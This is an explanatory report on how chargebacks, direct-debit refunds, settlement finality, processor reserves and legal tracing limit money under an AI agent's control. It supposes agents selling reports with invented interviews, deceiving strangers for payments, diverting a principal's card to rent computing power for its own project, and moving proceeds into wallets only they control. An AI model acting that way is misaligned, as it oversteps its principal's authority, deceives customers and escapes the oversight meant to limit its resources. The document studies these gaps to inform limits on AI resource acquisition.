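# Payment reversibility, chargebacks and settlement finality as limits on money obtained by AI agents

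## What it means for a payment to be final

Payment systems differ in how long a payment can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a purchase for weeks or months. A stablecoin transfer has no comparable means of reversal, because the designers of blockchains wanted transfers to be permanent. Stablecoins are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and the company that issues them redeems them. AI agents can now use both payment systems. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, here including paying, selling and holding money, normally on behalf of a person or company called its principal. If an agent ends up with money it should not have, can someone take it back?

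Money helps with almost any goal, so an AI system could have reason to acquire it even when its own goal is something else. It could use the money to rent computing power, for example, or to pay people to do things it cannot do itself.

An agent is not a legal person and cannot own money, so it usually holds money through an account in the name of a person or company, or through the secret key to a blockchain wallet. The *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a guide from the US law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists similar options for when an agent pays: a bank account, a virtual card and a stablecoin wallet. Legal title is therefore a poor indicator of what an agent can do with money. A more useful category is agent-obtained funds, meaning money under an agent's practical control, whoever legally owns it.

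### Three cases

Suppose that $500 is at stake each time.

In the sale, an agent writes a market report, a customer buys it, and $500 arrives in an account the agent can use. The sale may be legitimate, but there is a problem if the report was worthless or if the principal never agreed to let the agent trade.

In the diversion, an agent with access to its principal's card rents $500 of computing power for a project of its own. The $500 goes directly to the cloud company, which has done nothing wrong, and the agent gets computing time, which it uses up. Whether the principal can disown the payment is a separate legal question, since Wilson Sonsini points out that agency law attributes an agent's acts to the principal when the agent had actual, apparent or implied authority.

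In the deception case, an agent tells a stranger a false story and the stranger sends it $500. The stranger knowingly ordered the payment, but the reason for it was false. A payment system that checks only whether the right person gave the order will not detect the deception.

### One card payment and one stablecoin payment

Suppose the customer in the sale pays with a Visa card. According to Visa Europe's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2025), the seller passes the transaction to its acquirer (the bank or processor that takes card payments for it), the acquirer passes it to Visa, and Visa contacts the card issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card).

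The first stage is authorisation, in which the card issuer checks that the customer has the funds or credit and approves or declines the payment. Approval blocks the amount on the card but does not move the money. The block can last up to 7 days on a debit card and 28 on a credit card, according to *Authorization vs Clearing vs Settlement*, documentation from the payment processor PaynetEasy. The seller can cancel during that time at no cost. The customer cannot yet start a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the card network's dispute process, because there is no completed payment to reverse.

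Next, during clearing, Visa adds up transactions and fees and works out the net amount that each bank owes or is due (Visa Europe, 2019). In Canada, the network's rules prevent anyone from unilaterally revoking a payment that is authorised but not yet settled, and the obligation stands even if a bank becomes insolvent (Visa, 2025). The seller can still choose to refund the money.

At settlement, the banks pay what they owe. Card payments in the United States generally settle one or two days after the purchase, according to *Innovations in payments* (2020), a primer from the Bank for International Settlements. The acquirer pays the seller the price less a fee, and may hold back a reserve against later chargebacks. The customer can still ask for a reversal until the dispute window closes. Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes* lists a window of 120 days from the transaction for one type of Visa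 fraud dispute.

Suppose the same customer pays with 500 USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. The customer authorises the payment by digitally signing it with the private key to a wallet. In its 2022 guidance on stablecoins, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) distinguishes custodial wallets, where a company holds the key for the user, from non-custodial wallets, where the user holds it. A custodian can refuse to sign. With a non-custodial wallet, whoever has the key decides whether to sign, and that may be an AI agent.

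Clearing and settlement then largely merge. Computers called validating nodes check the signed transfer and record it on the shared ledger. They can reject a transfer that breaks the protocol's rules, but they don't check whether somebody cheated the customer. On some blockchains, there is a small chance, which shrinks over time, that the network will discard the entry. Once the entry is final, the customer has no dispute process, but the seller can send the tokens back, the stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze them, and a court can give orders to anyone within its jurisdiction.

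### Pull and push payments

The card payment and the stablecoin payment also differ in who initiates them. Castillo (2015), in *Push vs Pull payments flows (or Payer vs Payee-initiated payments)*, drew this distinction for the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body. In a push payment, the seller asks for payment, the payer's software instructs a processor to pay, and the seller receives proof of payment. In a pull payment, the payee's side collects the money from the payer.

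Card payments are pull payments, even though the customer taps the card. The customer authorises the payment, as PXP's *Push Payments* explains, and the seller's acquirer then pulls the amount from the cardholder's account. Direct debits work the same way under a standing mandate, and so do subscriptions on a stored card, where the payer need not be present. Wires, instant bank transfers and blockchain transfers are push payments.

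Cards and direct debits let payees collect money from other people's accounts, and both give payers a way to object afterwards. They could hardly keep their users otherwise. Push systems, such as bank transfers, presume that the payer meant to make the payment because the payer ordered it. The payer of a bank transfer can seek a recall, in which the sending bank asks the receiving bank to return the money, but the receiving bank may be unable or unwilling to comply. In the diversion, the principal can therefore dispute the payment through the card, whereas in the deception, a stranger who sent an instant transfer can at first only request the money back.

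### Final between banks, open to the cardholder

A card payment becomes final between the banks well before the dispute window closes. Visa reported 6.5 billion card payments in Canada in 2024, worth US$445 billion. It settles the banks' net positions daily, rather than each payment separately, through Lynx, the country's system for large bank payments, and that settlement is final on the day it is due. Visa also guarantees settlement, so an acquirer receives its money even if another bank defaults. Mastercard (2021) describes a similar guarantee, unlimited in amount, with an exposure that typically lasts a few days.

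The following example, which leaves out fees, shows how a chargeback can follow a final settlement. On Monday, Bank A's cardholders spend $1,000,000 at sellers whose acquirer is Bank B, and Bank B's cardholders spend $900,000 at sellers whose acquirer is Bank A. The $1,000,000 includes our $500. Bank A pays Bank B the difference, $100,000, and the transfer is final. Six weeks later the customer disputes the $500 and wins. Monday's settlement stands, and Bank B owes Bank A $500 as a new item in a later day's netting. Bank B then recovers the $500 from the seller if it can. If the seller's account is empty, Bank B bears the loss.

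A chargeback is a second payment in the other direction, which the network's rules require the acquirer to make. At Visa Europe, likewise, member banks can no longer revoke a payment after a certain point and must correct it by submitting a dispute. The customer's protection depends on that obligation and on the acquirer's ability to pay, so it can exist even when the original transfer is final.

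### A legal moment or a probability

The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, published in 2012 by the central banks' payments committee (now called the CPMI) and IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators, defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of money or some other asset. The definition also includes the discharge of a debt by the payment system or one of its members, as the underlying contract requires. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* also describes final settlement as "a legally defined moment" and contrasts it with a provisional transfer, which one or more parties keep the right to revoke. Settlement finality is the point after which, under the rules of the system, a transfer is unconditional and nobody can revoke it.

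Under the principles, a payment system should state where that point lies and reach it by the end of the day on which the payment is due. The law, including insolvency law, should also recognise the discharge. *Innovations in payments* explains that in a system that settles net, the failure of one bank before final settlement can force the others to unwind its payments and recalculate what they owe. A bank that was counting on incoming money may then fail too. Settlement finality is defined this way to protect banks from each other's failure and from liquidators trying to recover the money. The definition does not cover whether a cheated customer has a claim against a seller.

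The law determines when a payment becomes final, so a ledger alone cannot establish finality. The BIS guidance warns that a transfer can look complete on a blockchain while it is still legally open, or the reverse. If a ledger splits into competing versions, transfers recorded as final in one version may still be revoked through legal action outside the system. If no legal entity is responsible for the transfers, there may be no way to enforce the legal position when the ledger conflicts with it.

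Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and finance, argues in *Finality does not exist in payments* that professionals should treat finality as a probability distribution. The odds of reversal depend on the technology and organisations that carried the payment, the facts of the transaction, the relationship between the parties, and the governing law and regulation. In his view, wires are more final than card payments, but they can still be reversed in some cases. The odds also vary among card payments, because junior staff at the card issuer make most dispute decisions, and issuers with "premium" customers side with those customers more often.

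The argument rests largely on two examples. One is a 2016 transfer of Bitcoin, then worth about $70 million, which the US government partly reversed in 2022, although nothing in Bitcoin's code provided for a reversal. McKenzie puts the value by then at about $4.5 billion. The other is the "hold harmless", which banks use to return mistaken wires. An employee of the sending bank calls a counterpart at the receiving bank, the two agree within minutes to undo the transfer, and the sending bank promises in writing to cover the receiving bank if they are later found to have acted wrongly under the law. McKenzie guesses that a few days of such calls return as much money as the whole Bitcoin recovery.

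Both examples are good evidence that a payment can be reversed after the technology has finished processing it. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens when the payee resists. A hold harmless works because the institutions trust each other and the customers are mostly acting in good faith, which is what is missing in the deception. McKenzie adds that recovery is less likely across borders. The Bitcoin recovery took several federal agencies more than five years, and no government will make that effort for $500. By McKenzie's rough count, states rule on something like hundreds of thousands of payments a year out of billions. So even if almost any payment can be reversed, the chance that a particular one will be may still be very low.

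The formal definition and McKenzie's can both apply to the same $500. Settlement between the banks was final within days, but the customer still had a fair chance of getting the money back in week six. It is better to keep "settlement finality" for the legal moment and treat the chance of recovery as a separate quantity. Kahn and Roberds (2002) write that a society chooses how much finality it wants for each kind of payment, weighing the benefits against the cost of mistaken or fraudulent transfers. They also describe finality rules as a way of deciding who bears the losses when someone defaults.

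### Five kinds of undoing

People say that a payment "came back" about events that leave the money in quite different hands.

| What happens | Who acts | What the payer gets | What happens to agent-obtained funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The payee | The money | They fall, if whoever controls the account agrees to pay |
| Reversal under system rules, such as a chargeback | The payer's bank, through the payment system's process | The money | They fall if the account can cover it; otherwise the acquirer takes the loss |
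| Reimbursement by a third party | A bank, insurer or marketplace, from its own funds | An equal sum | Nothing |
| Freeze | A bank or stablecoin issuer, sometimes on a court's order | Nothing yet | They stay where they are, but the agent cannot use them |
| Court-ordered recovery | A court, and the officials who enforce its order | The money, if enforcement succeeds | They fall, if officials can reach the account, the key or the person behind it |

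A chargeback in the sale belongs in the second row, and the Bitcoin recovery belongs in the last. The 2016 entry still stands on the Bitcoin ledger, and the state took control of coins that had long been recorded there as someone else's.

Reimbursement and freezes are the easiest to mistake for recovery, but each does only part of what recovery does. If a bank reimburses the deceived stranger, the stranger no longer has a loss, but the agent still has $500 to spend. If a stablecoin issuer freezes the tokens instead, the agent can't use them, but the stranger is still $500 short. The third column of the table is therefore the most relevant to compensating victims, and the fourth to limiting what an AI agent could do with money.

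The diversion does not fit the table well because the agent has already exchanged the money for something else. A chargeback would return $500 to the principal and take it from the cloud company, but it would not undo any computing the agent had already done.

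## The case that card and direct-debit payments stay within reach for months

For weeks or months after a card or direct-debit payment, the payment system can take the money back without the seller's consent. On this view, an AI agent that earns $500 from a worthless market report could still lose the money long after the sale. If the agent sells a thousand such reports, each customer can complain without knowing about the others.

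The argument is stronger for AI agents because nobody has to find the agent. A chargeback applies to the seller's account, whoever or whatever operates it, so the customer doesn't need to know that an AI wrote the report or who owns the money. But a principal or an AI company that wanted to recover the same $500 would first have to notice that the agent had misbehaved.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025), Marino and Juels argue that agents with access to blockchains could do a categorically different kind of harm, partly because it would be so difficult to prevent or reverse. This contrast depends on the assumption that harm done through ordinary payments is easier to reverse. The detailed support for that assumption is in the payment systems' rulebooks.

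### From complaint to arbitration

A chargeback starts when the cardholder complains to the card issuer. The issuer can pass on the complaint only if it fits one of the card network's reason codes. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* explains that these codes determine what information the issuer must collect and whether the customer can dispute the payment at all. One fraud code, for payments that the cardholder did not authorise, made up 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*. Other codes cover goods that never arrived or did not match their description, and subscriptions that kept charging after the customer cancelled.

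Visa's rulebook (2024) has two codes that might fit the worthless report. One covers goods and services that are defective or not as described, including complaints about quality. The other covers sellers who misrepresented the terms of sale, but excludes complaints that are only about quality. Both require the customer to try to resolve the dispute with the seller first, and both limit claims to the unused part of a service or to returned goods. That limit is hard to apply to a digital file that the customer has already read.

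The customer may get the money back before anyone has decided who is right. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit-card payments. If an investigation takes more than 10 business days, or 20 for a new account, the bank must generally give the customer a provisional credit, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. The investigation can last 45 days, and the customer has full use of the credit during that time, according to the same publication's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*. But Regulation E deals with errors such as unauthorised transfers and wrong amounts, so a debit-card customer who bought a bad report has to rely on the network's rules and the bank's own practice.

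US credit cards come under Regulation Z. The card issuer has 30 days to acknowledge a complaint and two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve it, according to *Regulation Z, Plainly Explained*, a guide from Quavo, which sells dispute software. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

To recover the money from the seller's side, the card issuer files the dispute through Visa's system with a financial message for the disputed amount. The acquirer pays, and takes the amount from the seller under their contract. According to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, Mastercard passes the complaint to the seller before a formal chargeback, and the seller has 72 hours to give a refund or send evidence. If the seller does not respond, the formal process begins.

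A seller who disagrees can send evidence through the acquirer. Visa allows 30 days, and Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) allows 45. The evidence must address the specific complaint, so a seller accused of misrepresentation has to show that it described the terms accurately. If a cardholder denies having authorised a download, Visa lets the seller submit the time of the download and at least two further items, such as the buyer's IP address and location, or evidence that the same device and card were used for an earlier purchase that nobody disputed. If a bank misses a deadline, Visa closes the case and that bank bears the loss.

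If the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the banks enter pre-arbitration, a last exchange in which either can concede. After that, one of them can ask the card network to rule. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, says Visa has charged $600 for a ruling since April 2025. Neither bank has much reason to request one when only $500 is in dispute.

### One sale over 170 days

Suppose the agent advertises its report as based on interviews with 40 retailers. Three months later, the customer finds out that the agent invented the interviews. The customer asks for a refund, the seller refuses, and the customer complains to the card issuer. Under Visa's rules, the dispute could go like this:

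| Day | What happens | Where the $500 is, ignoring fees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer pays by card and the agent sends the report | With the card issuer, which has approved the payment |
| 2 | The acquirer pays the seller | In the seller's account, where the agent can use it |
| 95 | The card issuer files a dispute, and the acquirer pays it and debits the seller | With the card issuer, which credits the customer |
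| 120 | The acquirer sends the seller's evidence | With the acquirer |
| 145 | The card issuer sends statements from retailers who were never interviewed, and starts pre-arbitration | With the acquirer |
| 170 | The acquirer concedes | With the card issuer, and the customer keeps the credit |

The money moves back to the acquirer on day 120 because the acquirer's response in this type of dispute includes its own financial message. Whether the seller then gets the $500 back depends on its contract with the acquirer. If both banks used all the time Visa allows, the card issuer could still file for arbitration on day 195.

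Fraud disputes are shorter and less favourable to the seller. The acquirer has 30 days to contest the dispute, the card issuer has 30 days to answer, and the acquirer then has 10 days to file for arbitration. The card issuer keeps the money unless it concedes or loses.

In this example, the agent could use the $500 for 93 days before the dispute. The main objection to this view is that someone else may have to cover the chargeback if the agent has spent the money by then.

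### How long each window stays open

Two sets of rules with separate deadlines apply to a card payment. Consumer law determines what the card issuer owes its customer, and the card network's rules determine what the issuer can then recover from the acquirer.

Suppose that, in the sale above, the card issuer sent the statement listing the $500 on day 20. Under Regulation Z, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the customer's notice must arrive within 60 days of that statement, so by day 80. The complaint on day 95 misses that deadline but falls within Visa's 120 days. Visa's rules still allow the card issuer to file a dispute, but the customer depends on the issuer being willing to do so.

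Under the CFPB's official commentary, customers do not have to contact the seller before complaining that goods were not delivered as agreed. But Regulation Z excludes disputes about quality, according to Marqeta's *Disputes Regulation Z*, so a customer who bought a mediocre report would probably lose a claim if the seller had described it accurately.

| Rule | Window | Starts from | Grounds | Who is debited |
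|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, fraud | 120 days | The transaction | The cardholder did not authorise it | Acquirer, then seller |
| Visa, non-delivery | 120 days, and never more than 540 from processing | Processing, or the last expected delivery date | Goods or services did not arrive | Acquirer, then seller |
| Visa, misrepresentation | Usually 120 days, with the same 540-day limit | Processing, or receipt of the goods or services | The seller misrepresented the terms | Acquirer, then seller |
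| Mastercard, fraud | 120 days | The transaction | The cardholder did not authorise it | Acquirer, then seller |
| Mastercard, non-delivery | 120 days, with a 540-day limit for interrupted services | Settlement, the promised delivery date, or the date the customer learned that a service had stopped | Goods or services did not arrive | Acquirer, then seller |
| US Regulation Z (credit cards) | 60 days | The first statement showing the error | Unauthorised charges, or goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Card issuer, which may use a chargeback |
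| US Regulation E (debit cards and transfers) | 60 days | The statement listing the payment | Unauthorised or incorrect transfers | The payer's bank, which may recover through the network |
| UK Consumer Credit Act, section 75 | Usually six years in England and Wales | The breach of contract | Breach of contract or misrepresentation | Card issuer, which can claim from the seller |
| US ACH debit, consumer account | 60 days | Settlement | Unauthorised debit | The seller's bank, then seller |
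| US ACH debit, business account | Until the second banking day | Settlement | Unauthorised debit | The seller's bank, then seller |
| SEPA Core direct debit | 8 weeks | The debit | None needed | The seller's bank, then seller |
| SEPA direct debit, unauthorised | 13 months | The debit | Unauthorised debit | The seller's bank, then seller |

The Visa figures come from the April 2024 edition of its rules, and most of the Mastercard figures are from August 2023. *Dispute timeframes*, documentation from the large payment processor Adyen, gives the same limits for both networks, generally 120 days and at most 540 days in some cases.

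The 540-day limit matters most when an agent sells something for later delivery. If a customer pays today for a report due in a year, Visa's dispute window stays open until day 485. Payments for long subscriptions can also be charged back long after the sale. Mastercard gives the example of a customer who buys a lifetime membership for $1,000 from a seller that closes after three months. When a service has no end date, Mastercard treats it as lasting 18 months, so the card issuer can charge back the remaining 15 months' worth, or $833.

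The statutory deadlines are also less strict than they look. Under Regulation E, a bank cannot reject a claim about an unauthorised transfer solely because it missed the 60-day deadline, according to *Regulation E error resolution misconceptions and common errors* by the accounting firm Wipfli. The customer loses some procedural rights, such as provisional credit, but the bank must still apply the limits on the customer's liability.

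Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 has by far the longest window in the table. For items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, a credit-card customer has the same claim against the card issuer as against a seller that breaks a contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The window is long because this is an ordinary legal claim, which the customer may have to take to court if the issuer refuses to pay. It therefore protects the customer more than it limits the agent, whose money is at risk only if the issuer then recovers its loss from the seller.

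### Direct debits

Direct debits in the United States run over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network governed by rules from the organisation Nacha. Under those rules, the seller's bank is responsible for the authorisation of every debit it sends (Nacha, *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2014*, 2014). If a consumer reports an unauthorised debit, the consumer's bank can return it up to 60 days after settlement. Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) lists nine return codes with this deadline, seven of which require the consumer to state in writing that the debit was unauthorised.

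After the 60 days, the consumer's bank can still claim that the seller's bank broke its warranty that the debit was authorised. Nacha's *Limitation of Warranty Claims* (2021) allows such claims for the first 95 days after the first unauthorised debit settles, and in other cases for up to two years. The seller's bank often has a contract that lets it charge the seller for these claims. An agent that debited consumers' accounts without permission could therefore face claims long after the ordinary return window closed.

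SEPA direct debits, which collect euro payments across much of Europe, give payers even stronger rights. Under the main scheme, payers can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if they never authorised the debit, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*. The payer's bank refunds the full amount immediately and the system reclaims it from the seller, according to the payment company GoCardless. An agent could sell an excellent report and still lose the $500 on day 50. It might have a good claim to the money, but it would have to pursue it outside the direct-debit scheme.

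Business customers get much less protection than consumers. The SEPA scheme for businesses has no eight-week refund right. In the United States, a business customer's bank must return an unauthorised ACH debit by the opening of the second banking day after settlement, according to Nacha. An agent that sells to companies by direct debit may therefore have fairly secure income within days. The claim that payments can be reversed for months is much stronger for consumer payments.

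### Why the payer does not need a court

To recover $500 through a court, the customer would have to identify a defendant, prove a claim and enforce the judgment. A chargeback avoids most of this because the seller already agreed to the possibility of chargebacks in its contract with the acquirer. If a bank loses a dispute and does not pay, Visa debits that bank and credits the other one itself.

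In a chargeback, the customer's bank usually takes the money back first and the seller has to argue for its return, whereas in a lawsuit the seller keeps the money until the customer wins. An agent that ignores a chargeback therefore loses the money. An agent that contests it needs records of a real sale, which are harder to produce if no sale took place.

The process also handles far more cases than courts could. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, according to AllMind's *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools*, an automated news summary. Even if that figure is imprecise, it is probably over a hundred times McKenzie's rough count of the payments that states rule on. Apgar (2026) puts the value of card payments charged back in 2025 at $34 billion in *Chargebacks*, a report sponsored by Mastercard.

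If an agent steadily takes $10,000 a day by card and customers have 120 days to dispute a payment, they could in principle dispute about $1.2 million of its sales at any given time. They will usually recover much less, because most satisfied customers never complain, and neither do many dissatisfied ones. An agent that cheats nearly everyone is the most exposed, but only if its customers find out in time.

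### Sellers with many disputes

Chargebacks also threaten a seller's future income. Sellers with high chargeback rates may face penalties from their acquirers or lose their accounts, as the US law firm Goodwin warns in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

Visa's monitoring programme compares a seller's fraud reports and disputes with its number of transactions. AllMind puts the threshold for sellers at 1.5%. Above that, the fine is $8 for each fraud report or dispute, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025). A seller with 100,000 sales in a month and 1,600 fraud reports and disputes would be at 1.6% and owe $12,800, in addition to the chargebacks. The acquirer passes the fine on to the seller, who has 15 days to submit a plan for fixing the problem.

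Acquirers have lower thresholds of their own, starting at 0.5% across all their sellers. One seller with a very high rate can push up its acquirer's overall rate, so the acquirer has reason to close that account before the network intervenes.

A seller that loses its account may also struggle to open another. Mastercard runs a shared database of terminated sellers, known as MATCH, which acquirers check before they accept a new seller. Excessive chargebacks are one reason for a listing, and listings normally last five years. Other acquirers are allowed to accept a listed seller, but many will refuse.

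These sanctions limit an agent's future earnings more than they recover money it already has. They can also be slow to take effect, because Visa's programme gives first-time offenders a three-month grace period, according to PayPal's guide, although an acquirer can act sooner. The database lists businesses and their owners, so the sanction falls mainly on the principal. That gives principals a good reason to supervise their agents, but it would do little to deter an agent that did not care what happened to its principal's business.

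### The three cases

If the agent lied about the report it sold, the customer has a good claim. Mastercard's rules treat a parcel containing a brick as goods that never arrived, though it is less clear that a file full of invented figures would also count as non-delivery. If the report was good but the principal had never allowed the agent to trade, the customer has no complaint, and the principal cannot start a chargeback because the principal did not make the payment. The agent has money it should not have, but nobody has a ground for reversing the sale, because chargebacks protect payers and no payer was harmed.

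In the diversion, the principal would have difficulty finding a ground for the dispute. The cloud company delivered what the agent ordered, so the principal would have to claim that the payment was unauthorised, and whether it was depends on the agent's authority. According to TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It*, a company newsletter, no reason code covers an agent that misunderstood its instructions. The cloud company may also have strong evidence. Visa accepts emails or photographs that link the cardholder to the person who received the service, and an agent working from its principal's own email account would leave such a link.

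In the deception, the result depends on how the stranger paid. Card rules cover some deceptions even when the cardholder paid willingly. Visa's misrepresentation code includes business opportunities sold with a promise of income, technical support sold through inaccurate advertising, and services that falsely promise to recover lost money. If the agent's story took one of these forms, the stranger would usually have at least 120 days to dispute the payment. With a SEPA direct debit under the main scheme, the stranger would have eight weeks and would not need to mention the deception.

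An ACH debit is harder to return, because the stranger authorised it, even if the reason was false. A wire is harder still. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* notes that Regulation E excludes wires, so the stranger would have to rely on a recall.

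## The case that a reversal moves the loss without recovering the money

A chargeback can take money from the seller's account only if there is money in it. Suppose the agent that sold the invented market report spends the $500 on computing power on day 3. When the customer wins the dispute months later, the seller's account is empty and the acquirer bears the loss.

Sceptics argue that whenever a dishonest agent spends quickly, a chargeback moves the loss from the customer to the acquirer and nobody recovers the money. They add that chargebacks constrain an honest agent even less, because a reversal needs a complaint and its customers have nothing to complain about. If both points are right, chargebacks protect cardholders well but do very little to limit how much money an AI agent can accumulate.

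### Who pays when the seller cannot

When a cardholder disputes a $500 payment, the claim passes from the cardholder to the card issuer and then to the acquirer. Many small sellers use a payment facilitator, a company that handles card payments for sellers under its own contract with an acquirer. In that case, the acquirer claims the $500 from the facilitator, which claims it from the seller.

If the seller cannot pay, the loss moves up the chain until it reaches a company that can. OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the US regulator of national banks, explains that the acquirer is responsible for the facilitator and for every seller the facilitator has signed up. Other companies can promise to cover the acquirer's losses, but the promise protects the acquirer only if they have the money to pay. Many of the worst losses at banks came from sellers that outside sales firms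 had recruited, even where those firms had agreed to bear the losses. An acquirer can also buy insurance against chargebacks it cannot collect, which moves the loss to the insurer.

Stripe's service terms (2026) make the seller liable for the full amount of every dispute, whatever the reason or timing, unless the seller wins. If the seller's balance goes negative, the large payment processor's general terms (Stripe, 2025) allow it to collect the shortfall from any reserve, money it still owes the seller, the seller's bank accounts or a backup payment method. Stripe can also require a guarantee, including a personal one. According to the OCC, larger processors employ collectors who negotiate with the owners of the business or sue them.

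These rights apply to the account holder. Stripe requires the account holder to be a business, public body or non-profit, so it cannot be the agent itself. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Stripe's September 2026 revision makes any action an AI agent initiates legally binding on the account holder.

Stripe may well recover the $500 from the principal. But if the agent has put the proceeds in a wallet that only it controls, the principal pays for the chargeback and the agent keeps all the money. The sceptical argument therefore applies even when the seller is solvent, because the company that is legally the seller may not be the one controlling the money.

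### How much the processor still holds

Processors keep back some of a seller's money because the seller may be unable to pay later, and they can delay payouts. Stripe's help pages give two working days as a standard payout time, and its service terms allow a longer hold before a new seller's first payout.

Processors can also build up a reserve by setting aside a percentage of each sale. In a fixed reserve, the processor releases the money on a set date. In a rolling reserve, it releases each amount a set number of days after the sale. Reserves often last 90 to 180 days to cover late disputes, according to Terms.Law's *Understanding Stripe Account Reserves*. Online platforms that process their sellers' payments through Stripe can hold their own reserves.

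The payment processor Square says reserved money still belongs to the seller, whereas Stripe's European terms give Stripe title to it. In either case the agent cannot spend the money, so it does not yet count as money the agent has obtained.

Suppose the agent sells $10,000 of reports a month for six months. The processor keeps a 10% reserve for 180 days and pays out the rest almost immediately. Customers have 120 days to dispute a payment. Ignoring fees and treating each month as 30 days, the position at the end of the sixth month is as follows:

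- The agent has made sales of $60,000.
- Customers can still dispute the last four months of sales, or $40,000.
- The reserve contains 10% of all six months of sales, or $6,000.
- The seller's account has received the other $54,000.

If all the customers who can still dispute their payments do so and win, the processor has to return $40,000 but holds only $6,000. The other $34,000 has left its control, so it must collect that amount from the seller or bear the loss.

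Suppose the seller has nothing left. The customers get $40,000 back, but the agent loses only the $6,000 it never received. It has had the use of the other $54,000. The processor lost $34,000 of that, and the buyers from the first two months lost $20,000 because they complained too late.

The result depends heavily on the reserve and the payout delay:

| Reserve | Payout delay | Processor holds | Disputable sales it cannot cover |
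|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | $40,000 |
| 5%, kept for 30 days | None | $500 | $39,500 |
| 10%, kept for 180 days | None | $6,000 | $34,000 |
| 25%, kept for 180 days | None | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 10%, kept for 180 days | 30 days | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 25%, kept for 180 days | 30 days | $22,500 | $17,500 |
| None | 120 days | $40,000 | $0 |

The 5% reserve comes from an example in PayPal's documentation, and the 25% rate from an example in Stripe's help pages. In the fifth row, the processor holds $15,000, made up of the $6,000 reserve and the remaining 90% ($9,000) of the last month's sales. A 30-day payout delay therefore protects the processor as much as raising the reserve from 10% to 25%.

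To cover all $40,000 from a reserve alone, the processor would have to keep two-thirds of every sale. Few honest businesses could accept that, or wait four months for all their takings, because they have to pay staff and suppliers in the meantime.

A 10% reserve would easily cover ordinary disputes, though, even a careless seller's. The $6,000 is 15% of the disputable $40,000, far above Visa's 1.5% threshold for fines. The reserve falls far short only when a large share of customers complain, as one would expect if the agent had cheated nearly all of them.

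### Following money that the agent has passed on

The processor's contract gives it a claim against the seller, but normally not against anyone the seller has since paid. Stripe also takes a security interest in the money it owes the seller and in any reserve. That would do little to recover the $34,000 in the example, because Stripe would already have paid it out.

A defrauded customer may have a stronger claim than one whose only complaint is that a report was poor. The dissatisfied customer usually has just a claim for a debt or damages, which ranks alongside the seller's other unpaid bills. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, fraud victims can sometimes claim the money itself or whatever the wrongdoer exchanged it for. Identifying what the money became is called tracing. If the agent used the deceived stranger's $500 to buy a computer, the stranger might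 be able to claim the computer.

Tracing fails if nothing identifiable is left to claim, as when the agent has spent the money on computing time and used it. Tracing is also difficult when money from several sources goes into one account. Suppose the agent adds the stranger's $500 to an account containing $1,500, spends until only $200 remains, and then earns another $1,000. The stranger can usually trace no more than $200, because the later $1,000 came from somewhere else.

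The law also protects people who receive money in good faith. A business that accepts a payment in exchange for something of value can normally keep the money if it had no notice of the fraud. In the diversion, this rule would protect the cloud company. Without such a rule, every shop would have to investigate where its customers' money came from. Someone who received the $500 as a gift would have a weaker defence, because they gave nothing in return.

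The details vary between countries, and legal costs would usually make a claim for $500 pointless. Tracing is more useful against an agent that has saved a large sum than against one that spends its money as it arrives.

### Payments that nobody disputes

Reversibility is also a weak limit on money that an agent earns honestly. The OCC sorts chargebacks into technical problems, clerical errors, complaints about quality and fraud, all of which concern something that went wrong with the transaction. The payee being an AI is not a ground for reversal, so a customer who discovers that an AI wrote a good report has no right to a chargeback on that basis. If the seller had advertised the report as the work of a human analyst, the customer might be able to complain that it was not as described, but the ground would be the false description rather than the use of AI.

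Suppose the agent sells good reports, and customers successfully dispute one payment in 200. On sales of $10,000 a month, the agent loses $50 a month. After six months it has lost $300 and kept $59,700, before fees. The ordinary dispute window on its last sale closes four months after it stops selling. Even a SEPA direct debit, which payers can reverse without giving a reason, is returned only if someone requests it.

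Donors and investors may be even less likely to complain. A person who gives $500 to an agent's project because they like it has received what they wanted. A person who invests $50,000 in a company that an agent runs has accepted that the company might fail, and a bad investment is not a billing error. Both may have a claim if the agent lied to them, but otherwise they have no obvious ground for a reversal, even if they later decide that no AI should have so much money.

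A reversal that moves the loss without recovering the money leaves a serious gap if the aim is to limit the resources available to AI systems. An agent can buy the same amount of computing power with $50,000 whether it earned or stole the money.

The processor can sometimes reverse a payment when no customer has complained. Stripe's terms allow this if the seller was not authorised to accept the payment, or if the payment relates to activity that breaks the law or Stripe's terms. An agent that opened an account with false information could therefore lose its takings even if all its customers were satisfied. But the processor would first have to discover the problem, and it has little reason to investigate a seller with few disputes.

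### Why intermediaries are careful

Supporters of reversible payments can reply that chargebacks also affect how companies act before anyone complains. An acquirer that may have to pay for a seller's fraud has a reason to find out who the seller is and to hold on to some of the money. McKenzie argues that card guarantees let strangers trade with each other and did much to make internet commerce possible.

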